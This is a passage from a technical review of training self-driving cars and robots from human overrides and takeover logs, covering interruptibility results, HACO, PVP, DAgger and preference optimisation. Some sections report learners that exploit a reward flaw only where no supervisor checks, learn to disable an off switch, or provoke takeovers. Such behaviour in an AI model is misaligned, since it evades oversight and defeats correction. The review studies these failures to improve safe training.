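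Orseau and Armstrong proved an earlier result of this kind in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). According to Langlois and Everitt's summary, that paper studied interruptions that temporarily replace the policy with a fixed one, and found that Q-learning and a modified "Safe Sarsa" are unaffected by them, while ordinary Sarsa is affected. The 2021 paper extends the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the policy in any way.

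The guarantee for Q-learning requires the car to carry out every action in every state again and again. A supervisor who blocks every crash makes that impossible, so the guarantee does not cover the most dangerous actions. The model also assumes that an override depends only on the state and the policy. The supervisor who could see the half-hidden lorry violated this assumption, which is why the tight gap appeared to be worth 9.4.

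One of the paper's experiments shows what adapting can lead to. A program could do a task in simulation or for real, and could exploit a flaw in the reward in either. Doing the task properly earned 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in simulation and 3 for real. If the program chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there, which gave the program a reward of −3.

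Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw in the reward and were caught. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulated task, which had no oversight. Evolution strategies found the policy that earned the most reward, which was to do the task properly in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. All 100 training runs gave these results. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though they earned less, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward. A car that adapts to its supervision might similarly learn to drive carefully only where its supervisor checks.

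It isn't always good for a program to ignore changes to its actions. In another test, a program could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves became random. Programs trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it. Those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it, but in a separate test they learned to disable their off switch.

A designer can change what Q-learning learns by changing which action goes in the log. If the log contains the action the program chose, Q-learning treats the random moves as part of how the world works and learns to avoid the whisky. The same change in a car's log would teach Q-learning to rely on the safety driver. Which action the software logs can therefore decide whether the car learns to wait at the junction.

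A learner that ignores overrides also ignores the driver's objections to an uncomfortable ride. If the reward omits comfort, the driver behind the delivery van can cancel the harsh braking every morning and Q-learning will still assign it the highest value. The designer has to include the objection in the reward, for example as a penalty.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) later redrew the causal diagram of the Modified-Action Markov Decision Process, because the original could suggest that the learner sees the override before it chooses an action. The paper also questioned whether such diagrams reliably show a learner's incentives. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa do not use the diagrams.

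### Blocked actions and penalties in practice

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment with blocked actions in Atari games. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours, blocking catastrophic actions and substituting safe ones. The learner received a penalty for the action it had chosen. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's blocking and permanently took over from them.

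In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The blocking network prevented every catastrophe, but the trained player still attempted about one per hundred games. Once the player rarely tried the forbidden move, it rarely received the penalty, so its network forgot what it had learned, and the probability of the move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. A comparison player that received the penalty without the blocking never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could win in a game. So even a penalty of the right size may not keep a car out of the tight gap permanently.

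Reward clipping can also shrink the penalty. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used a program that clips every reward to +1 or −1. A penalty of 68 would therefore count the same as a penalty of 1, so the penalty could not outweigh the rest of the game.

The blocking network had weaknesses. In Road Runner, a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. After 16 million frames, the learner found a spot at the top of the screen where an early version of the network failed to block its death. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the network, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

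Training such a network would take much more of the supervisor's time if the car already drove well, because there would be few dangerous actions to label. Saunders and colleagues estimate that labelling in Pong would have taken 110 days instead of four hours if the player had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone.

In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained drones to fly between obstacles. They subtracted 5 from the reward for every step an expert controlled, when the maximum reward per step was 7. Their on-policy method left the expert's steps out of the policy update because the policy had not chosen those actions. The value estimates still included these steps, so the penalty lowered the estimated value of the drone's earlier actions. A second version also trained the policy to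 imitate the expert on the overridden steps.

Penalizing every step makes the total penalty depend on how long the human keeps control. An override of 20 steps adds up to a penalty of 100 before discounting, even if the expert could have returned control after five. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) penalize only the start of an override. Their penalty is 10, the same as for a collision, and they tested it in CARLA on an unprotected left turn and in congested highway traffic.

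The published algorithm credits outcomes to the executed action. It subtracts the penalty of 10 on the first step of human control, so the penalty lowers the recorded value of the human's action. If the supervisor makes the car wait instead of taking the tight gap, the learner records waiting as worth 2 − 10 = −8 and does not change its estimate for the gap. The method partly makes up for this by also training the policy to imitate the human's action. The low value then spreads backward to the car's earlier actions, which is where the penalty belongs. RLIF avoids the problem by applying the penalty to the step before the takeover.

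Wu and colleagues offer a proof that their penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the human always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable and always applies the same standards. They concede that this is hard in practice because people tire and differ from one another. Another weakness is that the proof scores the step as if the car had reached the unacceptable state, which the override prevented. With a perfect supervisor, the tight gap is worth 9 without a penalty and −1 with a penalty of 100, so the penalty does change which action is best, as it must to be useful.

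More recent methods combine these ingredients. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, HIL-SERL stores human corrections with both its demonstrations and the robot's own experience. *UniIntervene++* uses a second program that learns alongside the policy and decides when to override it and what action to take instead, with a human only as a backup. A supervisor that changes during training need not change Q-learning's target, because that target doesn't include overrides. But if an algorithm adapts to overrides, its best policy would keep changing with the supervisor.

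### Taking the supervisor away

Wang and colleagues tested their simulated drones in ten new layouts, with and without the expert. The version without imitation had an acceptable override rate while the expert was there. When the researchers removed the expert, it did worse than any other method:

| Training method | Test flights that ended in a collision, no expert |
| --- | --- |
| Overrides penalised, no imitation | 42% |
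| Copying recorded expert flights | 40% |
| Copying the expert's actions in situations the drone got into itself | 24% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with collisions | 22.5% |
| Overrides penalised, with imitation | 0% |

The penalty had taught the drone to stay away from places where the expert would take over, but the drone had never practised flying in them. Imitating the expert taught it how to fly there. The researchers had also discarded the roughly 5% of collisions that their programmed expert failed to prevent, so neither version trained on any crashes. Discarding the remaining crashes in the tight-gap example would raise the gap's apparent value from 8.5 to about 9, and the penalty needed from 68 to 74.

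The final tests of Wu and colleagues' driving policies also took place without a supervisor. On the left turn, their method covered an average of 21.3 metres before finishing or failing. Earlier methods by Wang and colleagues and Saunders and colleagues, adapted for driving, covered 20.4 and 20.9 metres. These differences are small, and a policy trained without any human guidance did about as well as the two older methods. In a harder version of the congestion test, Wang's adapted method got slightly further than Wu's. Human guidance clearly sped up training, but the evidence that it produced better drivers is weaker.

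Wang and colleagues considered this test too dangerous for their real drone, so the override rates, override times and flight times they report for it come from flights with a human ready to take over. Saunders and colleagues used a safer measure, counting how often the player attempted a forbidden move while the blocking network was on. A car could do the same if it logged both its chosen action and the driver's action at each override. In the tight-gap example, this log would show that the car chooses the gap every time, whereas a crash log would show one crash per 200 attempts.

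## Learning from human corrections during training

Several methods log both the car's chosen action and the driver's, assume that the driver's was better, and train the car from that comparison without a designed reward. The car drives in a simulator while a person watches with a steering wheel, gamepad or keyboard at hand. The person takes over when the car does something wrong and lets go once the problem has passed. Training runs in the background throughout, so the person can see within minutes whether the car has learned anything.

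### Mistakes that recordings don't contain

The simplest way to learn from a person is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the car to copy recorded driving. The car recovers poorly from its own mistakes, because good drivers rarely get into the positions those mistakes lead to. Suppose the car has a 1% chance per step of leaving the human's path and never returns, because the recordings contain no examples of how to do so. On average, it would be off the path for about 37 of the first 100 steps and 114 of the first 200. If it erred equally often but recovered at the next step, it would be off the path for only about one step in the first 100 and two in the first 200.

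Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The partly trained car drives, an expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reaches, and the learner adds these actions to its training data and retrains. *HG-DAgger* (2019), by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, lets the human decide when to take over and when to hand back control, and trains the car to copy what the human did in between. These corrections start from the situations the car's mistakes have created, so they show it how to recover from states that a careful driver never enters.

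HG-DAgger discards data from the stretches the car drove itself, and it doesn't learn which actions the human rejected. Expert Intervention Learning uses both kinds of information as constraints on the score of each action. HACO and Proxy Value Propagation also use both, but add temporal-difference learning, which spreads the information to states where nobody intervened.

### HACO: learning without a reward

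Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, call their method HACO. As before, a is the action the car chose and h is the human's replacement. On overridden steps, training reduces

Q(s, a) − Q(s, h)

so the rejected action loses value and the human's gains it. On every step, training also reduces the squared temporal-difference error

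[ γ( Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′ | s′) ) − Q(s, u) ]²

where u is whichever action the car carried out and a′ is what its own policy would do next. The reward has disappeared from the target. The term with α is a bonus for varied actions, taken from Soft Actor-Critic, and it encourages the car to explore whatever the human permits.

A car trained with only these two losses learns to provoke human takeovers. When Li and colleagues trained one this way, it drove straight for the edge of the road and never reached its destination in testing. The human takes over near the edge, and the human's actions have high values, so the car learns to assign high values to the actions that lead there.

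HACO therefore adds a cost at the first step of each override:

C = 1 − (a · h) / (‖a‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, each made up of a steering value and an acceleration value. A second value function adds up the expected future costs. The policy maximizes the first value function plus the exploration bonus, minus the second value function.

If the car brakes fully behind the delivery van, (0, −1), and the driver presses the accelerator lightly, (0, 0.3), the actions point in opposite directions, so the cost C is 2. If the driver instead takes over and brakes gently, (0, −0.3), C is 0, because the cosine ignores the size of an action. C therefore cannot detect braking that is only too hard, although the comparison of values still can.

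Li and colleagues chose the cosine because people react late, so a fixed cost would penalize a car that had already corrected itself. When they tried a fixed cost of 1, the trained car never left its starting point.

In the main experiment, a person trained the car on 50 road layouts in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with traffic, cones and warning triangles scattered at random. The car then drove alone on 50 other layouts. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the human drove 8,316. Over three runs, each with one human subject, the car reached its destination on an average of 83% of test drives. Soft Actor-Critic, trained with a designed reward and a penalty for crashes, had a success rate of 82% after a million steps.

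After training, HACO and Soft Actor-Critic were about equally safe, with 0.79 and 0.73 safety violations per test drive, while the human expert had 0.16. HACO was much safer during training, with about 30 violations compared with about 2,760 for Soft Actor-Critic. Behaviour cloning from an hour of recordings reached the destination on 1% of drives and HG-DAgger on 4%, though the HG-DAgger figure comes from a single run. In CARLA, HACO and an ordinary reinforcement learner both succeeded on 35% of drives in an unfamiliar town, but HACO needed 8,000 training steps and the other learner needed 500,000.

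### Proxy Value Propagation: fixed labels

HACO's comparison loss only pushes two values apart and doesn't say how far. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give each value a fixed target instead. Their method, PVP, labels the human's action +1 and the rejected one −1. On overridden steps, the loss is

[ Q(s, h) − 1 ]² + [ Q(s, a) + 1 ]²

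and on all steps, PVP adds the temporal-difference loss

[ Q(s, u) − γ max Q(s′, a′) ]²

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions.

Suppose all values start at zero, and each update moves a value a tenth of the way to its target. The driver cancels the hard braking behind the van. After one update, pressing the accelerator has a value of 0.1 and braking hard has a value of −0.1. One step earlier, the car was approaching the van and the driver did not intervene. The target for that step is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, so its value rises to about 0.01. After 20 updates, the two labelled actions have values of about 0.88 and −0.88. Once they reach +1 and −1, the target is 0.99 one step before the override and about 0.90 ten steps before it.

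The maximum always selects the driver's action, so only the +1 propagates to earlier steps, and a state where a driver once had to take over gets a high value. In the driving experiments, PVP builds on TD3, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action the current policy would take. The target for the step before the override is then −0.99 while the policy would still brake hard, and +0.99 once it has learned not to.

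The corrective action can also help when a car never pulls out of a junction. If the car lunges and the driver responds by steering into a safe gap, that action has a value of +1, while the value of waiting stays near zero because nobody has labelled it.

A seemingly simpler method gives the car a reward of +1 for the human's action and −1 for its own, but only the +1 can be used. A temporal-difference target needs the next state, and the state that would have followed the rejected action is unknown. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the car learned nothing however much the human helped, because it got the most reward by misbehaving until the human took over.

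PVP also draws half of each training batch from overridden steps and half from the car's own driving. Pulling away at the start of a drive takes only a moment, so in one large pool of data the examples of it are far outnumbered, and the car loses the ability to set off. Without this balancing, the success rate in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%. In MetaDrive, removing the temporal-difference loss reduced the success rate from 86% to 22%.

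Five students with driving licences and gaming experience took part. The following results come from MetaDrive, where each car trained for 40,000 steps:

| Controls | Method | Steps driven by the human | Crashes in training | Success when driving alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering wheel | HACO | 21,200 | 42 | 36% |
| Steering wheel | PVP | 10,300 | 12 | 81% |
| Gamepad | HACO | 28,400 | 55 | 0% |
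| Gamepad | PVP | 7,400 | 21 | 92% |
| Keyboard | HACO | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |
| Keyboard | PVP | 14,600 | 76 | 86% |

PVP is clearly better here, but HACO's 36% with a steering wheel is far below the 83% reported in the HACO paper, even though HACO had more training here and the two papers share three researchers. The second study used different people, different software and a different learning rate for HACO. Such details can evidently affect a comparison between two of these methods as much as the losses do. Peng and colleagues also chose the best version of each policy from its training run by its results in the test environment, which inflates all the figures.

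Cars trained with PVP still crashed 0.9 to 1.5 times per test drive, compared with 0.39 for human demonstrations. A drive counts as a success if the car reaches its destination, even if it crashes on the way.

### From the simulator to small robots

Human corrections are most valuable where trial and error would be dangerous, so it matters whether these methods work outside a simulator. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) tests one such method, PVP4Real, on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. PVP4Real keeps PVP's value losses and adds the behaviour-cloning term −ln π(h | s) to the policy loss, which makes the policy more likely to choose the human's action h in state s.

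Each robot learned from scratch in 2,000 steps, which is about seven minutes of supervision at five decisions a second. Including overheads, a session took less than 15 minutes. In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a 20-metre corridor using only colour and depth images. The comparison was behaviour cloning from roughly 2,000 steps of pure human demonstration, with 20 trials for each skill:

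| Skill in the corridor | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |

In the other task, the robots followed a walking person. When the person made a sharp turn, which had never happened during training, the four-legged robot kept up every time if it had been trained with PVP4Real and never if it had been trained with behaviour cloning.

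The robots are real machines with noisy cameras, but they carry no passengers, and the corridor has no traffic. The results are good evidence that corrections work better than demonstrations. However, the researchers didn't test PVP or HG-DAgger on the robots, so the results don't show that this way of using corrections is better than a simpler one. The paper doesn't report how many people supervised the robots.

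### Applying one correction to the next few states

A car that is about to steer into an obstacle will probably still be steering toward it a moment later, so the human has to correct nearly the same mistake several times. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses each correction more than once. Before the car acts, the software predicts the path the car would take over the next second if it repeated its current action, and draws this path on the screen. The human takes over if the path looks unsafe.

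At each overridden step, the learner assumes that the human's action h would also have been better than the car's action a in the next L predicted states. For each such state s̃, it reduces

−ln ρ( β ln π(h | s̃) − β ln π(a | s̃) )

where ρ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. It also copies the human's action in the state where it happened. If the policy makes the rejected action eight times as likely as the human's, the loss is 0.80. If the two are equally likely, it is 0.69, and if the policy favours the human's action eight to one, it is 0.59. Each comparison is therefore a fairly gentle push.

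The best horizon L in the driving test was 4, or 0.4 seconds. A shorter horizon used too little of the prediction, and a longer one made performance worse. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost six metres in 0.4 seconds, and a swerve that was right at the start may be too late by the end. The prediction can be crude. A version that assumed all other traffic stood still succeeded on 78% of drives, compared with 81% for one that used the simulator's own forecast.

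Five students took part in this study as well. After 10,000 steps, of which people drove 2,900, the car reached its destination on 76% of test drives. With PVP, it did so on 46% after the same number of steps, of which people drove 4,900. The whole session took 12 minutes.

Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a program as the supervisor, which doesn't benefit from a display of the predicted path. Training on the predicted states still raised success from 42% to 81%. With human supervisors, some of the advantage might come from the display, which makes it easier to step in early.

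### Sharing the credit between two actions

*Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), by Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, keeps a designed reward and uses human actions to speed up learning. When a person takes over, the learner compares its target with a mixture of two values:

λ Q(s, h) + (1 − λ) Q(s, a)

λ is the share of credit for what follows that goes to the human's action, with the rest going to the car's rejected action. Suppose the target is 10, the human's action is valued at 6, the car's at 2, and λ is 0.5. The mixture is 4, which is too low, so the learner raises both values. The rejected action's value therefore rises because the human did well. In the experiments, λ = 0.5 did worse than learning with no human weight during training. A λ that started at 1 and fell steadily to 0 did best.

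The published formula also has a problem on steps without a human action, where it sets the human's value to zero. With λ = 0.5, the mixture is then only half the value of the car's action. To match the target, the learner would have to double that value at every step, and the estimates would grow without limit. The researchers' software presumably applies λ only during interventions.

The simulated car could steer but not brake, and drove at 32–40 km/h. People took over every 20,000 steps rather than when they saw a reason to. On an unfamiliar coastal road, the best version earned an average reward of 235 per drive, compared with 78 without human weight and 36 for HG-DAgger. A drive needed a reward of 1,000 to count as a success. The human experiments used two random seeds, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants.

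### People and programs as supervisors

Cai and colleagues ran most of their driving comparison twice, once with human supervisors and once with a trained program as the supervisor. The program took control for one second whenever the car was predicted to crash, leave the road or drive too slowly.

| Method | Success, people | Share of steps driven by people | Success, program | Share of steps driven by the program |
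| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 76% | 29% | 80% | 20% |
| PVP | 46% | 49% | 56% | 25% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 23% | 52% | 33% | 27% |
| HACO | 11% | 63% | 36% | 26% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1% | 69% | 11% | 39% |
| The supervisor driving alone | 95% | – | 83% | – |

Training lasted 10,000 steps, except for Predictive Preference Learning with the program, which lasted only 6,000. Intervention Weighted Regression copies the human's corrections, as HG-DAgger does, but gives them extra weight.

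The people drove better than the program, but every method learned better from the program, even though the program took over less often. This is probably because the program follows one rule without delay, whereas people vary. HACO's performance fell the most when people replaced the program. It beat Intervention Weighted Regression with the program but lost to it with people, so testing only with the program would have ranked the two methods incorrectly.

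The driving simulations for PVP4Real also used a program instead of a person, and it took over when it would have been very unlikely to choose the car's action itself. Triggers based on single actions, like this one, matched real people less closely in the robot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. PVP4Real needed fewer takeovers than PVP in the driving simulations, but nobody has shown that this holds when a person does the takeovers in a simulated car.

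The amount of human data also understates the human effort these methods require, because it includes only the steps when a person is driving. In HACO's 50-minute session, the person drove for a little over a quarter of the time and had to watch closely for the rest.

### When the human's action isn't better

All of these methods depend on people choosing well. Peng and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of unwanted actions during training is at most

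(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

where κ is the rate at which the human misses an unwanted action, ε is the rate at which the human's own actions are unwanted, and ψ is the share of steps the human drives. With κ = 0.1%, ε = 1%, ψ = 37% and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.47. It covers only drives with the supervisor present, and it takes both error rates as given.

Sygkounas and colleagues tried to check individual interventions. They trained one network to predict the next image and reward, and another to predict crashes. They then used both to estimate what would have happened over four steps if the human had not intervened. They report that the estimates agreed with the human's choice 94.2% of the time. In their illustrated example, the human's drive earned a reward of 2.22 and the predicted alternative earned 2.04. Prediction error could account for this gap of 0.18, since the network's error averaged 0.06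 per step even on the training road and could add up to 0.24 over four steps. The check also uses the designed reward, so a correction made purely for a comfort term missing from that reward would count as a mistake.

Late reactions are a smaller problem for PVP than long overrides. If the car has already begun to correct itself when the driver takes over, both do nearly the same thing. The network then receives labels of +1 and −1 for the same action, and these cancel because the loss is smallest at a value of zero. The real mistake, a second earlier, has no label of its own. During a long override, PVP labels the car's proposed actions −1 for as long as the human holds the controls, so a three-second override in MetaDrive produces 30 rejections, even if the driver objected only to the first action.

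People also choose differently between equally good options. If the car is about to pass a stalled vehicle on the right and the driver goes left, PVP labels left +1 and right −1. If the next driver overrides a left pass by going right, the labels for each side average to zero, and the car may choose either. Copying is riskier because a policy that can represent only one average steering angle will learn to drive straight at the stalled vehicle if it copies equal left and right turns. Both PVP4Real and Predictive Preference Learning include a copying term, though their other losses may counteract this.

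Fatigue influenced the design of PVP. Policies that choose actions partly at random make the car jitter, and participants found it exhausting to watch for a wobble turning into a swerve. PVP therefore always takes the action its policy rates best. When PVP used a partly random policy instead, its success rate in CARLA fell from 73% to 20%, and people had to drive for almost twice as many steps. Participants also rated how relaxed they felt during training on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most relaxed, and gave PVP 4.7 and HACO 2.3. But no session lasted much more than an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours afterwards, so the studies don't show how corrections change over a safety driver's working day.

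Some later work tries to protect the car from poor supervisors. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), by Huang, Sheng and Chen, presents PE-RLHF, which chooses between the human's action and one from a rule-based driver built on a traffic model. It aims for a policy at least as good as the rule-based driver even when the human performs badly. This should help with a drowsy supervisor, but it could also overrule a passenger who objects to something the traffic model doesn't represent. An earlier method from the same group, HAIM-DRL, uses the same kind of human supervisor and also trains the car to disturb surrounding traffic as little as possible.

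The car also learns the supervisor's habits, including those that come from using a particular control device. People tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limit, and HACO, which does not bound its value estimates, learned these extreme actions and never completed a test drive. In another of HACO's test scenes, the car could have passed a vehicle on either side and went right, which the researchers attribute to the human's preference.

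The cars learn caution in the same way. People usually get a car out of danger by slowing it down, so training assigns high values to slow actions. Li and colleagues found that their trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, more so than cars trained on a designed reward. A customer might well override such a car for being too slow, as the Porsche commuters often did.

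## Learning from recorded takeovers of deployed cars

In a simulator, a supervisor can correct a car's mistake and soon see whether the car repeats it. Once customers are driving the car, engineers instead receive *takeover logs*, which are stored records of the sensor data, planned motion and human control around each override. Learning from these logs is *offline*, meaning the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot try out new actions.

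### What the log contains

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected takeover logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars' driving model uses seven cameras and laser scanners. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it ranks highest. When a driver or safety tester takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including the model's plans and what the human did. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments with about four million usable frames.

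Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Braking, traffic signals and everything else made up the remaining 8.4%. These categories describe what the car was doing, not why the driver took over, so a lane change that only frightened a passenger counts the same as one that would have hit a lorry.

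Ren and colleagues write that takeover records give a model feedback from its own driving on the road, citing *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Haohan Yang and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026). The feedback is hard to use for two reasons.

One problem, which also occurs in live training, is that the log contains the plan the driver rejected but not its outcome. Even if the driver had not taken over, the car would have followed only the first tenth of a second of that plan before making a new one.

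The recorded path also mixes the car's mistake with the human's response. A model that learns by imitation trains, at each moment, to reproduce the car's path over the next six seconds. Two seconds before a takeover, that path consists of two seconds of the car's error and four seconds of the human correcting it. Copying it teaches the model to make the mistake and then recover. Drivers also react late, so the correction starts later than it should.

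### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues make up versions of the recorded path in which the human reacted sooner. Let p(k) be the car's recorded position k seconds from now, measured from where it is now. To move the correction earlier by Δ seconds, the learner skips the next Δ seconds of the recording and attaches the rest to the car's present position:

p′(k) = p(k + Δ) − p(Δ)

If the driver's takeover comes two seconds after the current moment and Δ is 1.5 seconds, the correction in the new path starts after half a second. The researchers make five versions, with Δ from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The Porsche algorithm also moved the start of an override earlier, but it used one fixed rule.

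Shifting a manoeuvre in time also shifts it along the road. At 36 km/h, a car travels 15 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a swerve shifted 1.5 seconds earlier begins and ends 15 metres sooner, although the obstacle has not moved. Some shifted paths left the drivable area on a sharply curved ramp and in a right turn at night. A shifted path can also start at the wrong speed if the driver had already begun to brake. The researchers reject a path if its initial speed is off by more than 5 m/s or its heading by more than 30°, so speed jumps of up to 18 km/h can remain.

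The shifted paths are therefore only candidates. The learner adds the model's 32 plans and three randomly stretched or squeezed variants of each, for a total of 133 alternatives to the recorded path. The model's plans cover cases where the human did not need to intervene.

### Scoring the alternatives

A second neural network, the *scorer*, rates each candidate in its scene. On ordinary driving, and on the human's driving after a takeover, it learns to prefer whichever candidate lies closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson gets a tenth of its usual weight, and a further loss applies:

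ln( 1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt) )

Here s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s_alt is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. If the recorded path scores one point above this average, the loss is 1.31, and if it scores one point below, the loss is 0.31. Training lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives as a group, but doesn't indicate which alternative is better.

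The loss is crude because it penalizes the recorded path equally whether the car or the human drove most of it. A path recorded from just under six seconds before the takeover is nearly all the car's own driving, and one recorded from a tenth of a second before is nearly all human correction. If the takeover was needless, the penalty may help, because the car's original plan is among the alternatives it favors.

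The researchers replace the recorded path with the best candidate as the training target, but only in those six seconds and only if the candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. This changed 34% of the targets in that window. They then retrain the parts of the driving model that produce and rank paths. When they dropped both restrictions and replaced the target whenever any candidate scored higher, 78% of targets changed and the resulting car did slightly worse.

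### From 71% to 82%

To test the retrained model, the researchers rebuilt 596 scenes from takeover logs kept out of training. Their simulator renders what the cameras and laser scanners would have recorded along the car's simulated path. The main comparison uses the 587 scenes that ran properly for every method.

| Training | All scenes | Cut-ins | Junctions | Unprotected left turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
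| Deployed model, no further training | 70.87% | 86.94% | 67.72% | 42.55% |
| Copying the recorded paths | 75.30% | 84.90% | 74.07% | 63.83% |
| Targets chosen by hand-written rules | 75.13% | 86.12% | 71.43% | 59.57% |
| Training the model directly on the scorer's ratings | 77.34% | 88.16% | 76.72% | 70.21% |
| Selective replacement of targets | 81.60% | 92.65% | 77.25% | 72.34% |

Plain copying successfully handled 26 more scenes than the deployed model, and the full method handled another 37. Copying also made the car slightly worse when another vehicle cut in, as one would expect if it had learned to respond late.

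The gain over copying depends heavily on the settings. With three shifted versions, up to 1.5 seconds early, the car passed 75.93% of scenes, hardly more than with copying. With five versions, up to 2.5 seconds early, it passed 81.48%. Perhaps supervisors were often two seconds late to intervene. But a jump of more than five points between neighbouring settings could also be partly luck, and the published tables give only one figure for each setting. The researchers compared these settings on the same scenes used for the main result, which probably inflates that result.

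The other traffic in these scenes follows its logged path whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than it did on the road, the vehicle behind doesn't slow down, and if the car edges out at a junction, other vehicles don't make room. A test counts as a success if the model produced a valid path and the car hit no vehicle, person, obstacle or kerb. The paper lists no check of comfort or of whether the car took the correct turn, although navigation was the most common reason for a takeover. In one scene, the deployed model braked at 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian. The retrained model braked sooner, reached 3.8 m/s² and stopped in time, which is obviously better, but the test would also pass a car that braked that hard on an empty road.

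The first row of the table shows that the deployed model passed 71% of the scenes when left alone, even though a human had originally taken over in every one of them. Some of those takeovers were presumably needless. Others may have been prompted by problems that the checks ignore, such as a missed exit or a rough ride, and in some scenes the reconstruction may have failed to reproduce the danger. The pass rate isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

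Ren and colleagues propose sending retrained models to cars over the air, but they report no road tests of the retrained model. They mention *World Engine*, another 2026 project, which uses fleet logs to generate dangerous traffic situations for further training and reports improvements on the road.

### Preferring the expert's action

Training a car to copy a correction raises the probability of the human's action but doesn't single out the car's mistake. *Preference optimisation* trains on a comparison between the human's action and the car's. Its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), comes from work on language models.

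DPO starts from a policy that earns as much reward r as it can while staying close to a reference policy π₀, much as RIFT stays close to its prior policy. The best such policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), where β sets how strongly it holds to the reference. Solving this for the reward gives

r = β ln(π / π₀) + a term that is the same for every action

If the probability of preferring one action to another is a logistic function ρ of the difference in their rewards, the common term cancels, and the learner can fit the policy to the preferences without estimating a reward.

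Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, apply a simplified version to takeovers in CARLA. It drops the reference policy, which leaves the comparison that Cai and colleagues used, and adds a margin m:

−ln ρ( β ln π(h | s) − β ln π(a | s) − m )

Here h is the expert's action, a is the car's, and β and m are both 0.1. The rejected action is always the action the policy currently ranks highest, so once the policy ranks the expert's action highest, the two are the same and training stops. The margin therefore never forces a gap between them.

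The expert is a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the car's by more than a set amount. After collecting these takeovers, the researchers trained the car to copy the expert, as DAgger does, then applied the preference loss, and then collected new takeovers with the improved car. They tested the result on 220 routes full of difficult traffic situations. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with how well the car follows the rules.

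| Further training | Driving score | Routes finished in time without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Copying only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference loss only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both, one round | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Both, four rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Each part helps a little and both together help more, but a fifth round brought no further improvement. A hand-written rule that presses the accelerator when the car has stood still for too long had already raised the driving score from 56.28 to 61.82, a larger gain than the first round of takeovers produced.

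The car's comfort score on the benchmark rose from 20.40 to 22.89, but several models that drive worse score above 40. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the braking and swerving that safety requires, and a car that rarely reacts to anything does ride more smoothly. But the expert scores only 22.33 for comfort. (Their table swaps its comfort and efficiency figures.) Training a car to prefer what this expert does therefore gives no reason to expect a much smoother ride.

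With real logs, the comparison has a further weakness, because it assumes the human's correction was better than the car's plan. Ren and colleagues trained a version of their scorer on such pairs, and the car passed 76.31% of scenes, against 81.39% with their own loss. They avoided pairs in their own loss because nobody knows how the rejected plan would have turned out, and because training on pairs rewards a late correction simply for being human. Other methods form pairs without takeovers. According to *FROA-Drive*, *DriveDPO* builds them from similarity to human driving and from safety scores.

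### A warning before the takeover

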